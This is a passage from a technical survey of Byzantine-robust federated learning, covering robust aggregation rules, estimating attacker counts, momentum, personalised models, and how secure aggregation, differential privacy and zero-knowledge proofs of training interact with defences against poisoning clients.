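A κ within a constant factor of the ideal can still be too large to be useful. For Krum with mixing, the proven κ is up to 56 times the ideal. With 100 clients and B² = 4, a single malicious client is then enough to push κB² above 1, so the guarantee covers no attackers. The known κ for the trimmed mean without mixing covers three malicious clients in this case, and the theoretical limit is 16. Between three and 16, these proofs don't show whether the trimmed mean works or fails.

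More recent work has narrowed some of these gaps. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that holds for it in every case, and show that earlier values researchers had thought tight were too high. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum, which averages the updates with the best Krum scores instead of picking only one. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the paper's formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 updates. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.125, so MultiKrum's is at least four times this lower bound.

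Ruan and colleagues showed that no analysis relying on κ alone can improve the guarantee for rules with a larger κ. For any κ with κB² below 1, they constructed a problem and a rule with that κ for which the error never falls below the order of κG²/(1 − κB²). They designed the rule to do as badly as its κ permits, so the median or the trimmed mean may do better than its κ suggests, but proving this would require another property of the rule.

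The defence also takes more computing time. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the error that never goes away from the error that further training removes. Normally, more clients speed up training, because averaging their updates cancels random noise. They proved that for a robust rule with a given κ, part of the computation does not shrink as clients join, because κ multiplies the spread of the individual updates, which adding clients does not reduce. They also devised a method, for the kind of losses that neural networks have, that reaches the limits on both lasting error and computation, up to logarithmic factors.

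### What if the server guesses f wrongly?

The trimmed mean, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing all need a value for f, which the server has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the guess g differs from the true number of malicious clients.

If g is too low, a rule can fail completely. For example, if a trimmed mean is set for three attackers and four each send a huge number, one of those numbers stays in the average, and the attackers can make it as large as they like. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then diverge, even on well-behaved problems.

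If g is too high, the error stays finite but grows. For any rule that can withstand g attackers, they found a problem with B = 0 on which standard training ends with a loss at least

gG² / (2μ(n − f − g))

above the minimum. With 100 clients, five of them malicious, and G² = μ = 1, a correct guess gives 0.028 and a guess of 20 gives 0.13. Even with no attackers at all, a guess of 20 gives 0.125.

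This happens because a rule guaranteed to withstand g attackers must return the shared value whenever n − g updates are identical, since the other g updates might all be malicious. If those g clients are honest, their updates still have no effect in any round.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The attackers sent random noise. The table shows test accuracy when the clients had similar mixtures of classes ("even") and when they had very different ones ("uneven").

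| Attackers the rule allows for | None present, uneven | None present, even | Four present, uneven | Four present, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 52% | 78% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 48% | 78% | 55% | 76% |
| 7 | 43% | 78% | 44% | 74% |

Guessing at random would score 10%. When clients have similar data, it is sensible to overestimate the number of attackers, because allowing for seven lowers the score by about two percentage points, while allowing for one too few ruins the model. With very uneven data, either choice risks a large loss, since allowing for seven attackers when there are none lowers the score by 22 points. Random noise is a crude attack, so the results with four attackers probably make the defence look stronger than it is.

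Selecting clients at random makes the guess even harder. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 100 clients per round. On average ten are malicious, but in about one round in 50 there are 17 or more. Over 3,000 rounds, a rule designed to tolerate 16 would face too many attackers about 60 times. Larger rounds reduce this variation. With 6,500 clients per round, the malicious share hardly ever differs from 10% by more than one or two percentage points. These figures assume that attackers cannot influence which clients the server selects.

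### Models large enough to fit every client

The lower bound is proportional to G², so it vanishes if G = 0. This happens when a single model fits every honest client's data as well as possible, which very large ("overparameterised") models can often do. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach an exact optimum despite attackers. As the model approaches the optimum, all honest gradients approach zero and so become more alike, which means a malicious update can differ less from them without standing out. The robust rule has to adapt as this spread shrinks, so they require rules that do not need to know the spread in advance.

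The result holds only if B² < 1/(60cδ), where δ is the assumed share of malicious clients and c is a constant that measures the quality of the rule. If c were 1 and a tenth of the clients were malicious, B² would have to be below 0.17. The later analysis by Allouah and colleagues requires only κB² < 1, but no analysis can remove the condition on B altogether. In the example with completely flat losses, the error is unlimited once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), even though G is zero.

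Karimireddy and colleagues expect most realistic deep-learning models to be large enough for G = 0. That seems plausible for labelled photographs, where clients rarely disagree about what a picture shows, but less so for next-word prediction on a keyboard. If one person usually follows "see you" with "tomorrow" and another with "soon", no single prediction suits both, however large the model, unless its input distinguishes the two people. A large model may also have many optima that fit the honest clients' data equally well. Any of them meets the standard of low loss, but the one that training reaches may not be the model that the honest clients would have trained alone.

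### Clients whose data overlap

Exact recovery is also possible when the clients' data satisfy 2f-redundancy, which means that any n − 2f honest clients would have the same best model as all the honest clients together. With 100 clients (n) and ten attackers (f), any 80 honest clients would have to be enough to determine that model.

To see why this suffices, imagine that every client sends the server its complete loss function. The server looks for a group of n − f clients in which every subgroup of n − 2f has the same best model. The honest clients form such a group, so at least one exists. Any group the server finds has at most f malicious members, so it contains at least n − 2f honest clients. Their best model is also the best for all the honest clients, and every subgroup shares it, so the server can identify it. The search would take far too long in practice, but it shows that the loss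 functions contain enough information to find this model despite the malicious clients.

Real data seldom satisfy the condition exactly. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) studies a weaker version, in which the best models of the subgroups lie within some distance r of the best model of the larger group. Under this weaker condition, an algorithm can come within 2r of the honest clients' best model, but no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a distance smaller than r.

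Redundancy is realistic when many sensors measure the same thing, or when a company distributes copies of its own data among its machines. It is unrealistic where federated learning is most useful, such as when a few hospitals hold all the cases of a rare disease. Leaving those hospitals out changes the best model, and the other hospitals have no data that could replace theirs.

### Letting clients average over time

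Not all of the spread between honest updates comes from differences in data. To save time, clients usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so two clients with identical data still send different updates. (Noise that clients add to protect privacy widens the spread further.)

In 2021, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that this batch noise alone causes a lasting error for a large class of methods. Ruan and colleagues call these methods permutation-invariant, meaning that shuffling the clients' updates would not change the result. Such methods have no memory of what each client sent before. Their error is at least of order (f/n)σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, even if all clients have the same data. An attacker can send a slightly wrong update in every round, within the range of the noise, and the small errors accumulate.

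Momentum gets round this impossibility. Instead of its latest gradient g, each honest client sends a running average,

new m = β · old m + (1 − β) · g,

where β is slightly below 1. This averages over roughly 1/(1 − β) past gradients, so β = 0.9 averages over about ten. The noise in different rounds largely cancels, and a steady bias from an attacker becomes easier to see.

Ruan and colleagues proved that momentum removes the part of the lasting error due to noise but leaves the part due to heterogeneity. Without momentum, the error is of order κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²), and momentum removes the σ² term. Their experiments on MNIST, with 17 clients, four robust rules and no attackers, are consistent with this. When clients had similar data but computed each gradient on a single image, momentum brought training roughly level with plain averaging. When clients had very different data and used batches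 of 64, momentum made hardly any difference, and the gap to plain averaging remained.

Momentum also requires clients to take part repeatedly. A hospital that joins every round can keep a running average of its gradients, but a phone selected only once has no earlier gradients to average. If the phone is selected again after several weeks, its earlier gradients come from a much older model.

### A list of models when attackers are the majority

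All these methods fail if at least half the clients are malicious. One person can reach that share by registering thousands of fake clients, which is called a Sybil attack. No algorithm that must return a single model can then guarantee a good result, but an algorithm that may return several can guarantee that at least one of them is good. In the earlier example, where the honest average could be 0 or 0.25, a server that returned both numbers would be certain to include the right one.

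*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. The server keeps a list of q models. In each round it picks one of them and one client at random, lets the client train the model, and adds the result to the list. Each client then receives all q + 1 models and votes for one. Honest clients vote for the model with the lowest loss on their own data. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

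The list has to be long enough to keep the honest clients' choice. If 30% of clients are honest and they agree, their model receives at least 30% of the votes. With q = 3 there are four candidates, and the honest clients' model could come last only if the other three also had at least 30% each, which is impossible because the total would be at least 120%. In general, q must be at least 1/γ rounded down, where γ is the honest share. At the end, each client tests the remaining models on its own data and uses the one that works best.

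The proof of convergence assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, that the loss has a single minimum, and that the server knows a lower limit on γ. The first assumption is the most restrictive, because if honest clients' data differ, they may vote for different models and split their 30% of the vote, and the attackers can then outvote each of them. Training is also slow, because each round uses only one client's update, and that client is often malicious. Liu and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which combining several updates per round worked better.

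### More personal and less shared models

The lower bounds discussed so far apply when all clients share one model. Giving each client its own model removes much of the difficulty, because the server no longer has to decide whether an unusual client should influence everyone else's model. At the extreme, each client trains alone, so attackers cannot affect its model, but it also learns nothing from the other clients.

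Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, studied the ground in between. Each of n clients has m examples and wants to estimate its own d numbers, and an attacker may replace all the data of f clients. The best numbers for different honest clients lie within a distance h of some common centre. In the simplest case, where each client estimates an average from normally distributed data, the error for the worst-off honest client must be at least of the order

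√(d/(mn)) + min(h, √(d/m)) + (f/n)/√m.

The first term is the statistical error that would remain if all clients were alike and pooled their data. The second is the error added by differences between clients, which never exceeds √(d/m), the error of a client that trains alone. The third is the error caused by attackers, which shrinks as clients collect more data. In the bounds for a shared model, however, this error persists no matter how much data each client has, as long as honest clients disagree.

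Suppose 100 clients have 10,000 examples each and estimate 100 numbers, and ten of the clients are malicious. Leaving out constants, a client that trains alone has an error of 0.1. If the clients are identical, pooling their data would reduce this to 0.01, and the unavoidable harm from the attackers adds only 0.001, so cooperation is clearly worthwhile. If h is 0.1 or more, cooperation brings no improvement in the worst case.

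Many popular methods for personal models do not reach this limit. They typically give each client its own parameters but penalise their distance from a shared centre. Tian and colleagues proved that for several broad families of such methods, the attackers' term can be √d times larger. That raises the term from 0.001 to 0.01 in the example, and the factor would be 1,000 with a million parameters. Their own method filters the clients' gradients by looking for directions in which the gradients vary more than honest data would explain. It comes within logarithmic factors of the lower limit over a broad range of cases, provided that the losses are well behaved near their minimum and extreme gradients are rare.

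## Does keeping client data and updates private make defence harder?

The median, Krum and the other robust rules described so far need the individual updates as input. Many federated systems hide these from the server because they can leak private data. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy adds random noise, so that anyone who sees the updates or the finished model learns very little about any one client. A system can use both. Robust rules need a lot of computation under secure aggregation and are less accurate under differential privacy.

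### Adding up numbers the server cannot see

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 1, 1 and 491, and C is malicious. All arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, so 1,493 counts as 493. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, say 420 for A and B, 310 for A and C, and 875 for B and C. In each pair, the first client adds this number to its update and the second subtracts it.

- A sends 1 + 420 + 310 = 731.
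- B sends 1 − 420 + 875 = 456.
- C sends 491 − 310 − 875 = −694, which counts as 306.

The server adds these up and gets 1,493, which wraps around to 493, the true sum of the updates. The secret numbers cancel out because each is added once and subtracted once. Individually, the three messages look like random numbers, and the malicious client's happens to be the smallest. Honest updates of 164, 164 and 165 would have given the same total. The median of the real updates is 1, but the server can't calculate it.

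*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol, which does this for every weight of the model. If clients drop out halfway, the protocol reconstructs their secret numbers, which would otherwise fail to cancel. The protocol protects privacy but does not guarantee a correct sum, because a client that uses inconsistent secret numbers can make the result arbitrary. Even if all the secret numbers are consistent, a single client can move the sum anywhere, because a plain sum is a linear rule.

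One compromise is to sum the clients' updates in small random groups and apply a robust rule to the group sums. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called SHARE that works this way. As with bucketing, one malicious client corrupts its whole group's sum. Clients also lose some privacy, since the server sees each group's sum and not just the total.

### Proof that an update is short

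A different approach keeps the sum but restricts what can go into it. In RoFL, each client sends its update in a sealed form that the server can add up without opening. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that every weight in the update lies within a set range, or that the update's total length is below a limit, without revealing anything else about the update. The server discards any update whose proof fails. RoFL needs only one server. Clients' updates stay private even if that server is malicious and colludes with some clients, but the limits are enforced only if the server carries out the checks.

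For an update of 8,192 weights, the client took 5.5 seconds to prove that each weight was in range, and the server took 0.57 seconds to check the proof, both on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. The sealed update and its proof took up about 1.6 MB, compared with 33 kB for the same weights as ordinary four-byte numbers. Because the client's work grows in proportion to the size of the model, Lycklama and colleagues also let the server check only a random sample of the weights, which it picks after the client has committed to its update. If 1% of the weights are out of range and the server checks 1,000, it misses all of them about once in 23,000 attempts. If only one or two weights are out of range, the server would usually miss them.

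Checking a sample of the weights is not enough to limit an update's total length, because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers return to zero at 10,000, a weight of 100 has a square of 10,000, which counts as 0. A very long update could then pass as a short one, so RoFL needs a proof that every weight is small.

*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) gives a much more efficient way to detect this. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. (On the clock of 1,000, C could split 491 into 731 and 760.) Each server adds up the shares it receives, and only the two totals together reveal the sum of the updates. To check a client, the servers multiply each hidden weight by a random choice of −1, 0 or 1 and add up the products. If the update is short, the result is almost certainly small, but if its squares have wrapped round, the result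 is probably large. With enough repetitions, the chance of accepting an update that is too long can be as low as 2⁻⁵⁰.

PINE increases the data a client sends by 22% when the model has 10,000 weights and by 0.5% when it has a million. Earlier exact checks on split updates added more than 1,500%. But clients have to trust that the two servers will not pool what they receive. Lycklama and colleagues chose a single server because they consider such trust hard to arrange in practice.

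*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes EIFFeL, a system that allows more general checks than a check on length and drops the updates that fail, while keeping the rest private. Touat and colleagues call these checks heuristic because passing them does not give the kind of error bound that a robust rule has. They also note that in DP-BREM+, a later system built on EIFFeL, each client must send more data as the model grows and as the number of clients, or of attackers the system must withstand, increases.

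### What a short update can still do

Limiting each update's length to M stops the attack with 491, because one of n clients can then contribute at most M/n to the average. A malicious client can still contribute that much in a harmful direction in every round.

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on the size of updates against backdoor attacks, using models that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update. A suitable limit prevented this, even though the attackers knew the limit and had designed their updates to stay within it.

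They then let one malicious client take part in every round. The limit kept its success rate below 10% when it tried to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones. But for European-style sevens, which are rare in the data, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. For the photographs, a backdoor that labelled one airline's planes as trucks took 500 rounds to reach 50%. Honest clients seldom have such rare inputs, so their updates do little to remove the backdoor. With more attackers, common inputs became vulnerable too. The attack on ordinary sevens succeeded more than half the time when about 27% of the clients in each round were malicious.

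These attackers were similarly effective against rare inputs when they trained honestly on mislabelled examples instead of crafting their updates. No check of an update's length can detect this. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a defence against every possible attack is probably unattainable, and Rothblum and colleagues write that no method can completely prevent model poisoning.

Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a fixed limit on their length that is tight at first becomes loose later. RoFL can instead set the limit to 1.5 times the median of the lengths clients report. Nobody has to verify these reports, because the median stays within the range of the true lengths as long as fewer than half of the clients lie. However, the server learns roughly how long each update is, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a minor loss of privacy.

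### When the clients are anonymous too

Taking part in training can itself be sensitive, so some systems also hide which clients contribute. This makes persistent attackers harder to deal with, because if ten updates fail their length check, the servers cannot distinguish ten clients that each made one mistake from one client that tried ten times.

VeilFL addresses this by adding anonymous credentials to PINE. Each client's credential produces a pseudonym that stays the same within a round but changes in the next, so the servers can detect double submissions. After a double submission or a failed length check, a committee can reveal a code that links the fault to earlier ones by the same client without identifying the client. Once the linked faults reach a set number, a second committee can help identify the client. Mishra and colleagues chose this gradual procedure because an honest client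 may exceed the length limit by accident.

Preparing a submission takes a client 2.1 milliseconds, checking it takes 3.0 milliseconds, and the extra data amount to 1,248 bytes. These figures exclude the time and data that PINE itself requires. The system relies on two servers that follow the protocol and do not collude, a trustworthy registration authority and public log, and enough honest members on each committee. A client that submits once per round and keeps its harmful updates within the length limit commits no fault, so the committees do not act against it. Mishra and colleagues state that such updates are out of scope, as are attackers who register many fake clients.

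### Calculating a median in secret

In principle, a system can keep updates secret and still use any robust aggregation rule. Secure multi-party computation lets a group of machines calculate any agreed function of their private inputs while revealing only the result. A server can therefore get the same median from hidden updates as it would from visible ones. The difficulty is that sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes far more computation than adding them.

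Comparing less information about each model saves work. In Lu's *SRFed* (2026), clients encrypt their models so that the server can calculate only how far each layer points in the direction of the same layer in the current shared model. The server groups the clients by these values and filters out the suspicious ones. The scheme assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn about the clients' data. Lu considers attackers who swap labels or add random noise to their models. A client could presumably change its model freely in all the other directions if it kept these few values similar to those of honest clients.

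Giskard, the system of Touat and colleagues, replaces the server with small committees of clients that calculate the median of each weight. To avoid sorting, they find the median by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose nine honest clients hold the numbers 1 to 9, a tenth client is malicious, and all numbers must lie between 0 and 16. The committees first ask whether each client's number is at most 8. If at least six of the ten say yes, the search continues in the lower half, otherwise in the upper half. If the malicious client always says no, the search tests 8, 4, 6 and 5, the yes counts are the same four numbers, and the result is 5.5. If it always says yes, the result is 4.5. The committees check that each hidden answer is a 0 or a 1, so a malicious client can change each count by at most one. The real system also adds noise to the counts for differential privacy.

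Giskard requires that fewer than a quarter of the clients be malicious. Although it is designed to reduce communication, it still needs an enormous amount. Touat and colleagues calculated this by counting every number that their protocol sends. With 1,000 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and ten questions, the busiest client may have to send and receive 392 GB. With a million clients, the figure is about 2 TB. These amounts are for the median of a single weight, and they grow in proportion to the number of weights. Still, having a single committee do all the work takes up to 722 times as much communication per client in the largest network they considered.

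Cost also influences which rule a private system can use. In a test without encryption, 25 of 100 clients attacked a model for handwritten digits. With moderately uneven data, Giskard's median reached 96% accuracy under one attack, and a more elaborate filter called CAF reached 99%. With very uneven data, the median fell to 18% while CAF stayed at 97%. But CAF repeatedly searches for the directions in which updates vary most, and this is too expensive to do on hidden numbers. (The attackers in this test could see the honest updates, which they could not do inside Giskard, so the median might do better in practice.)

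Some systems encrypt the model as well as the updates during training. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection and Availability* that this makes harmful clients harder to notice, because nobody can see whether the model is getting worse. They propose releasing a noisy copy of the model for inspection from time to time. Inspecting it can show that something has gone wrong, but not which client caused it.

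The conflict between secure aggregation and robust rules therefore depends on how much computation is needed and whom the clients must trust. Faster cryptography could remove much of this conflict, but the median would then work only as well as it does when the server can see each client's update.

### Noise hides attackers as well

Differential privacy limits how much the outcome may depend on one client. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that are the same except for one client's data. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Q of possible outcomes,

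P(outcome in Q, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in Q, given D′) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no outcome becomes more than about 11% more likely because of what one client's data contain. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In a weaker version, D and D′ differ in just one record, such as one patient in a hospital's files. The usual way to satisfy either version is to clip each gradient to some maximum length C and then add random noise.

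If clients don't trust the server, each has to add noise to its update before sending it. Suppose the model has a million weights, C is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Over all the weights, the noise has a length of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An honest update is then mostly noise, and a malicious one can be ten times as long as an honest gradient without its length looking unusual. Averaging cancels most of the honest clients' noise, but the attackers can all push in the same direction. Robust rules don't solve this, because their error grows with the spread of the honest updates, which the noise greatly increases.

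A malicious client can also leave out the noise, or replace it with values that help its attack. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to defences such as MultiKrum or the trimmed mean can still seriously degrade models trained under local differential privacy.

It helps to add the noise after the updates have been combined, instead of having each client add its own. Touat and colleagues compared the two approaches for a model that recognises handwritten characters, with 11,850 clients, 24% of them malicious. At the same, rather weak level of privacy (ε = 100), adding noise to Giskard's counts gave 63% accuracy under the most damaging attack. When each client added its own noise, accuracy was 16% with CAF and 10% with the median. CAF was the more robust rule without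 noise, so when the noise is added can matter more than which rule is used. But adding noise afterwards without a trusted server requires the clients to run resource-intensive secret computation like Giskard's.

### The trilemma when clients do not trust the server

No algorithm can avoid this conflict altogether. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, studied a server that follows the protocol but is curious about the data, so that everything a client sends must already be differentially private. Their guarantee protects single records. If each client has m records and the model has d weights, the final loss must exceed the best possible loss by an amount of order

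d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy with no attackers, and the last is the cost of robustness with no privacy, which is already familiar. The middle term is the extra cost of having both.

The proof of the middle term uses one client's dataset, f datasets in which every value is −1, and n − f − 1 datasets in which every value is +1. The server does not know who is honest, so its answer has to be reasonably accurate for every possible group of n − f honest clients. If the answer were too accurate, it would reveal the average of the first client's dataset more precisely than differential privacy allows. A robust server has to take an unusual client into account, in case that client is honest, but privacy limits how closely the server's answer can reflect that client's data.

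The middle term is f/d times the first. With 100 malicious clients and a million weights, the extra error is only a ten-thousandth of the error from privacy alone. However, this requires an aggregation rule that can cope with noise in many dimensions. For the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the known guarantee has a middle term d times larger, which in this example would be 100 times the error from privacy alone.

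Allouah and colleagues' rule relies on independent noise spreading evenly in all directions, whereas attackers who want to move the average have to push in a common direction. The server measures how much each possible group of n − f updates varies in the direction where it varies most, then averages the group for which this figure is smallest. For losses with a single, well-shaped minimum, this matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. But with 100 clients and ten attackers, the server would have to examine about 17 trillion groups. The rule is therefore infeasible for large systems, which have to accept a weaker guarantee or find a faster rule.

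### The price of privacy with a trusted server

Hospitals or banks may be willing to let a legally accountable server see their updates, and worry only about what other clients and outsiders can learn from the models it publishes. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, worked out the limits for this case. Their guarantee protects everything that an honest client holds, and not just single records. They proved that for any such algorithm there is a problem on which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which would be zero at the best model, is at least of order

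(f/n)G² + P + (f/n)P, where P = dG² log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²).

The first term is the error added by robustness. The second, P, is the error added by privacy. It grows with the number of weights, because each weight needs noise, and shrinks with the number of honest clients, because each client is easier to hide among many. The third term is P multiplied by the share of malicious clients. It comes from a construction with three groups of clients, whose data average to a positive value, a negative value and zero. The best model depends on which of them are malicious, and no private algorithm can reliably tell the cases apart.

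The number of records per client does not appear in the bound. In the worst case, all of a client's records are identical, so extra records add no information.

The table gives the three terms for a model with 100,000 weights, G = 1 and δ = one in a million. The theorem does not specify constant factors, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Setting | Robustness | Privacy | Privacy times f/n |
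|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clients, 1,000 malicious, ε = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.0068 |
| Same, with ε = 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 20,000 clients, 2,000 malicious, ε = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| 20,000 clients, 1,000 malicious, ε = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.0008 |

Halving ε quadruples both privacy terms and leaves the error due to robustness unchanged. If the share of attackers stays the same, doubling the number of clients divides the error due to privacy by four but doesn't reduce the error due to robustness. A very large system can therefore make the error due to privacy small, leaving the error caused by heterogeneity.

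The third term matters little. Since fewer than half of the clients are malicious, it is always less than half of the second term, and the theorem ignores constant factors of that size. With a trusted server, the penalties for privacy and robustness roughly add up, with no large extra penalty for combining them.

### An algorithm that comes close to the limit

Xiang and colleagues also devised an algorithm, ByzULDP, to match their bound. The server adds the noise, and the amount needed depends on how far one client can change the result. With some robust rules, one client can change it a lot. Suppose 501 clients hold −1 and 500 hold 1. The median is −1, but if a single client switches from −1 to 1, the median becomes 1. The noise would have to hide this jump of 2, however many clients there are. A trimmed mean that discards the 250 largest and 250 smallest values would move by only 2/501,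 or about 0.004.

ByzULDP therefore uses the trimmed mean. Clients clip their gradients and send running averages, as in the momentum method for removing batch noise. Before trimming, the server mixes each client's message with the previous round's noisy result. Everyone already knows that result, so one client's data affect only the rest of the mixture, and less noise is needed to hide them. Without this step, the guarantee no longer holds for neural networks, because the noise accumulates over the rounds.

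For losses with a single, well-shaped minimum, the lasting error matches the lower bound up to constants and the ratio between the loss's sharpest and shallowest curvature. For neural networks, a gap remains between the two in the privacy part. The proof also requires B² ≤ 1/(600κ). No rule can have a κ below 1/8 against 10% malicious clients, so B² must be below 0.014 at best. This is far stricter than the limit set by the breakdown point, and it means the guarantee covers only clients whose gradients differ little in scale.

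In tests with 1,000 clients, each holding two classes of images and 250 of them malicious, the trimmed mean did best of all the rules once privacy protection was added. Centred clipping also reached a useful accuracy, but the median and the geometric median did not. The noise these two rules need for privacy does not shrink as more clients join.

The known guarantees are considerably stronger when clients can trust the server. Xiang and colleagues compare ByzULDP with CafCor, an earlier method that gives clients the same kind of privacy without a trusted server. When the model has more weights than there are clients, the part of the error that comes from combining privacy and robustness is of order fd/n² for CafCor and fd/n³ for ByzULDP, a factor of n smaller. These are upper bounds, so a better method for an untrusted server may exist.

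### Privacy as a form of defence

Clipping and noise also restrict attackers. If a trusted server clips every update to length C before averaging n of them, one client can change the average by at most 2C/n, and the noise may mask a change that small. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work that found privacy and robustness can help each other when the server is trusted.

The definition of differential privacy explains why. If changing one client's data makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, changing the data of f clients makes none more than e^(fε) times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 0.1, ten malicious clients can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely as it would have been with honest data. A hundred could make it up to 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee barely limits them. A system needs a very small ε to withstand many attackers this way, and the noise this requires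 greatly reduces accuracy.

The guarantee must also cover whatever the malicious clients send. ByzULDP's guarantee protects only honest clients, and its robustness comes from the trimmed mean instead. Someone other than the client must also enforce the clipping, since an attacker will not clip its own update. With secure aggregation, the server cannot enforce it directly, but it can require each client to prove that its update is within the length limit, using a method such as RoFL or PINE.

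Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against the rare-input backdoors that a length limit lets through, because noise makes it harder for a model to memorise a few unusual examples. But a model has to memorise unusual examples to serve honest clients who have them, and noise strong enough to suppress the backdoors may also keep the model from learning those examples.

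## Would proof that every client computed honestly solve the problem?

A malicious client can prove that its update is short and still choose the update's direction. A stricter system could make every client prove that it followed the training procedure exactly. The server could then reject all forged updates, and attackers would have to rely on data poisoning. Several techniques can provide such proof, with very different overheads, but none can show that a client's data are true.

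### Repeating the work

The simplest check is to repeat the computation and compare the results. Suppose volunteers train a model on public text. The server can give the same batch of text to 2f + 1 of them and accept the majority's answer, which is correct if at most f of them are malicious and the honest ones get identical results. With less computation, the server can recompute a random 5% of the updates and expel anyone it catches cheating. A client that cheats 60 times then has about a 5% chance of going undetected. The server also decides which text each volunteer uses, so volunteers cannot poison the data, although somebody may have poisoned the public text beforehand.

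Another client can't check a hospital's training by repeating it, because that would require the hospital's private patient records. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that existing schemes based on replication need an outside auditor who can rerun the training. The hospitals would have to trust that auditor with their data.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that protects the program and its data even from the machine's owner. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes remote attestation, a procedure that lets someone elsewhere check that a program ran in an enclave. The enclave issues a signed report on what it ran, and the signature shows that the report came from a genuine enclave. A single-use number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

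In that system, the clients check the server. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes attestation as a defence against malicious clients. This generally takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the processor just runs the training. However, every client needs suitable hardware, and the defence depends on the manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody extracting a signing key. The newer Gboard system doesn't need enclaves on phones because it trains on protected server hardware.

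### Proving the training without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof of training requires no special hardware. The client first publishes a commitment to its dataset, which hides the data but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that running the agreed algorithm on that data produces its update. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, lists three requirements. An honest client must always be able to produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the algorithm yields the model. The proof must reveal nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

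Proving a whole training run is much harder than proving a single prediction. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and consists of many steps that each depend on the previous ones. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second computation for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, almost as long as the computation itself. The paper also reports that zkDL, which uses graphics processors, proves each training step in less than a second for a network with 10 million weights.

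Liang and colleagues report that a third system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. If a client takes 20 steps per round, its proof would take under 20 seconds at zkDL's speed and about five hours at Kaizen's. These figures come from different networks and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

For large language models, Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step with current techniques. In their system, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves only how well the committed model does on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

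These times do not depend on how long the model was trained, because the proof does not cover training. A federated server could use this method to test a client's model without seeing the weights. But it would need representative test examples, as FLTrust does, and a model with a backdoor could pass the test.

### Training logs and their forgery

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced an alternative that needs less computation. The trainer logs intermediate versions of the model and the examples used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that each result is close to the recorded one, allowing for small variations introduced by graphics processors. The protocol's main purpose was to prove that someone had done the work of training a model, so its security depends on forgery taking at least as much computation as training.

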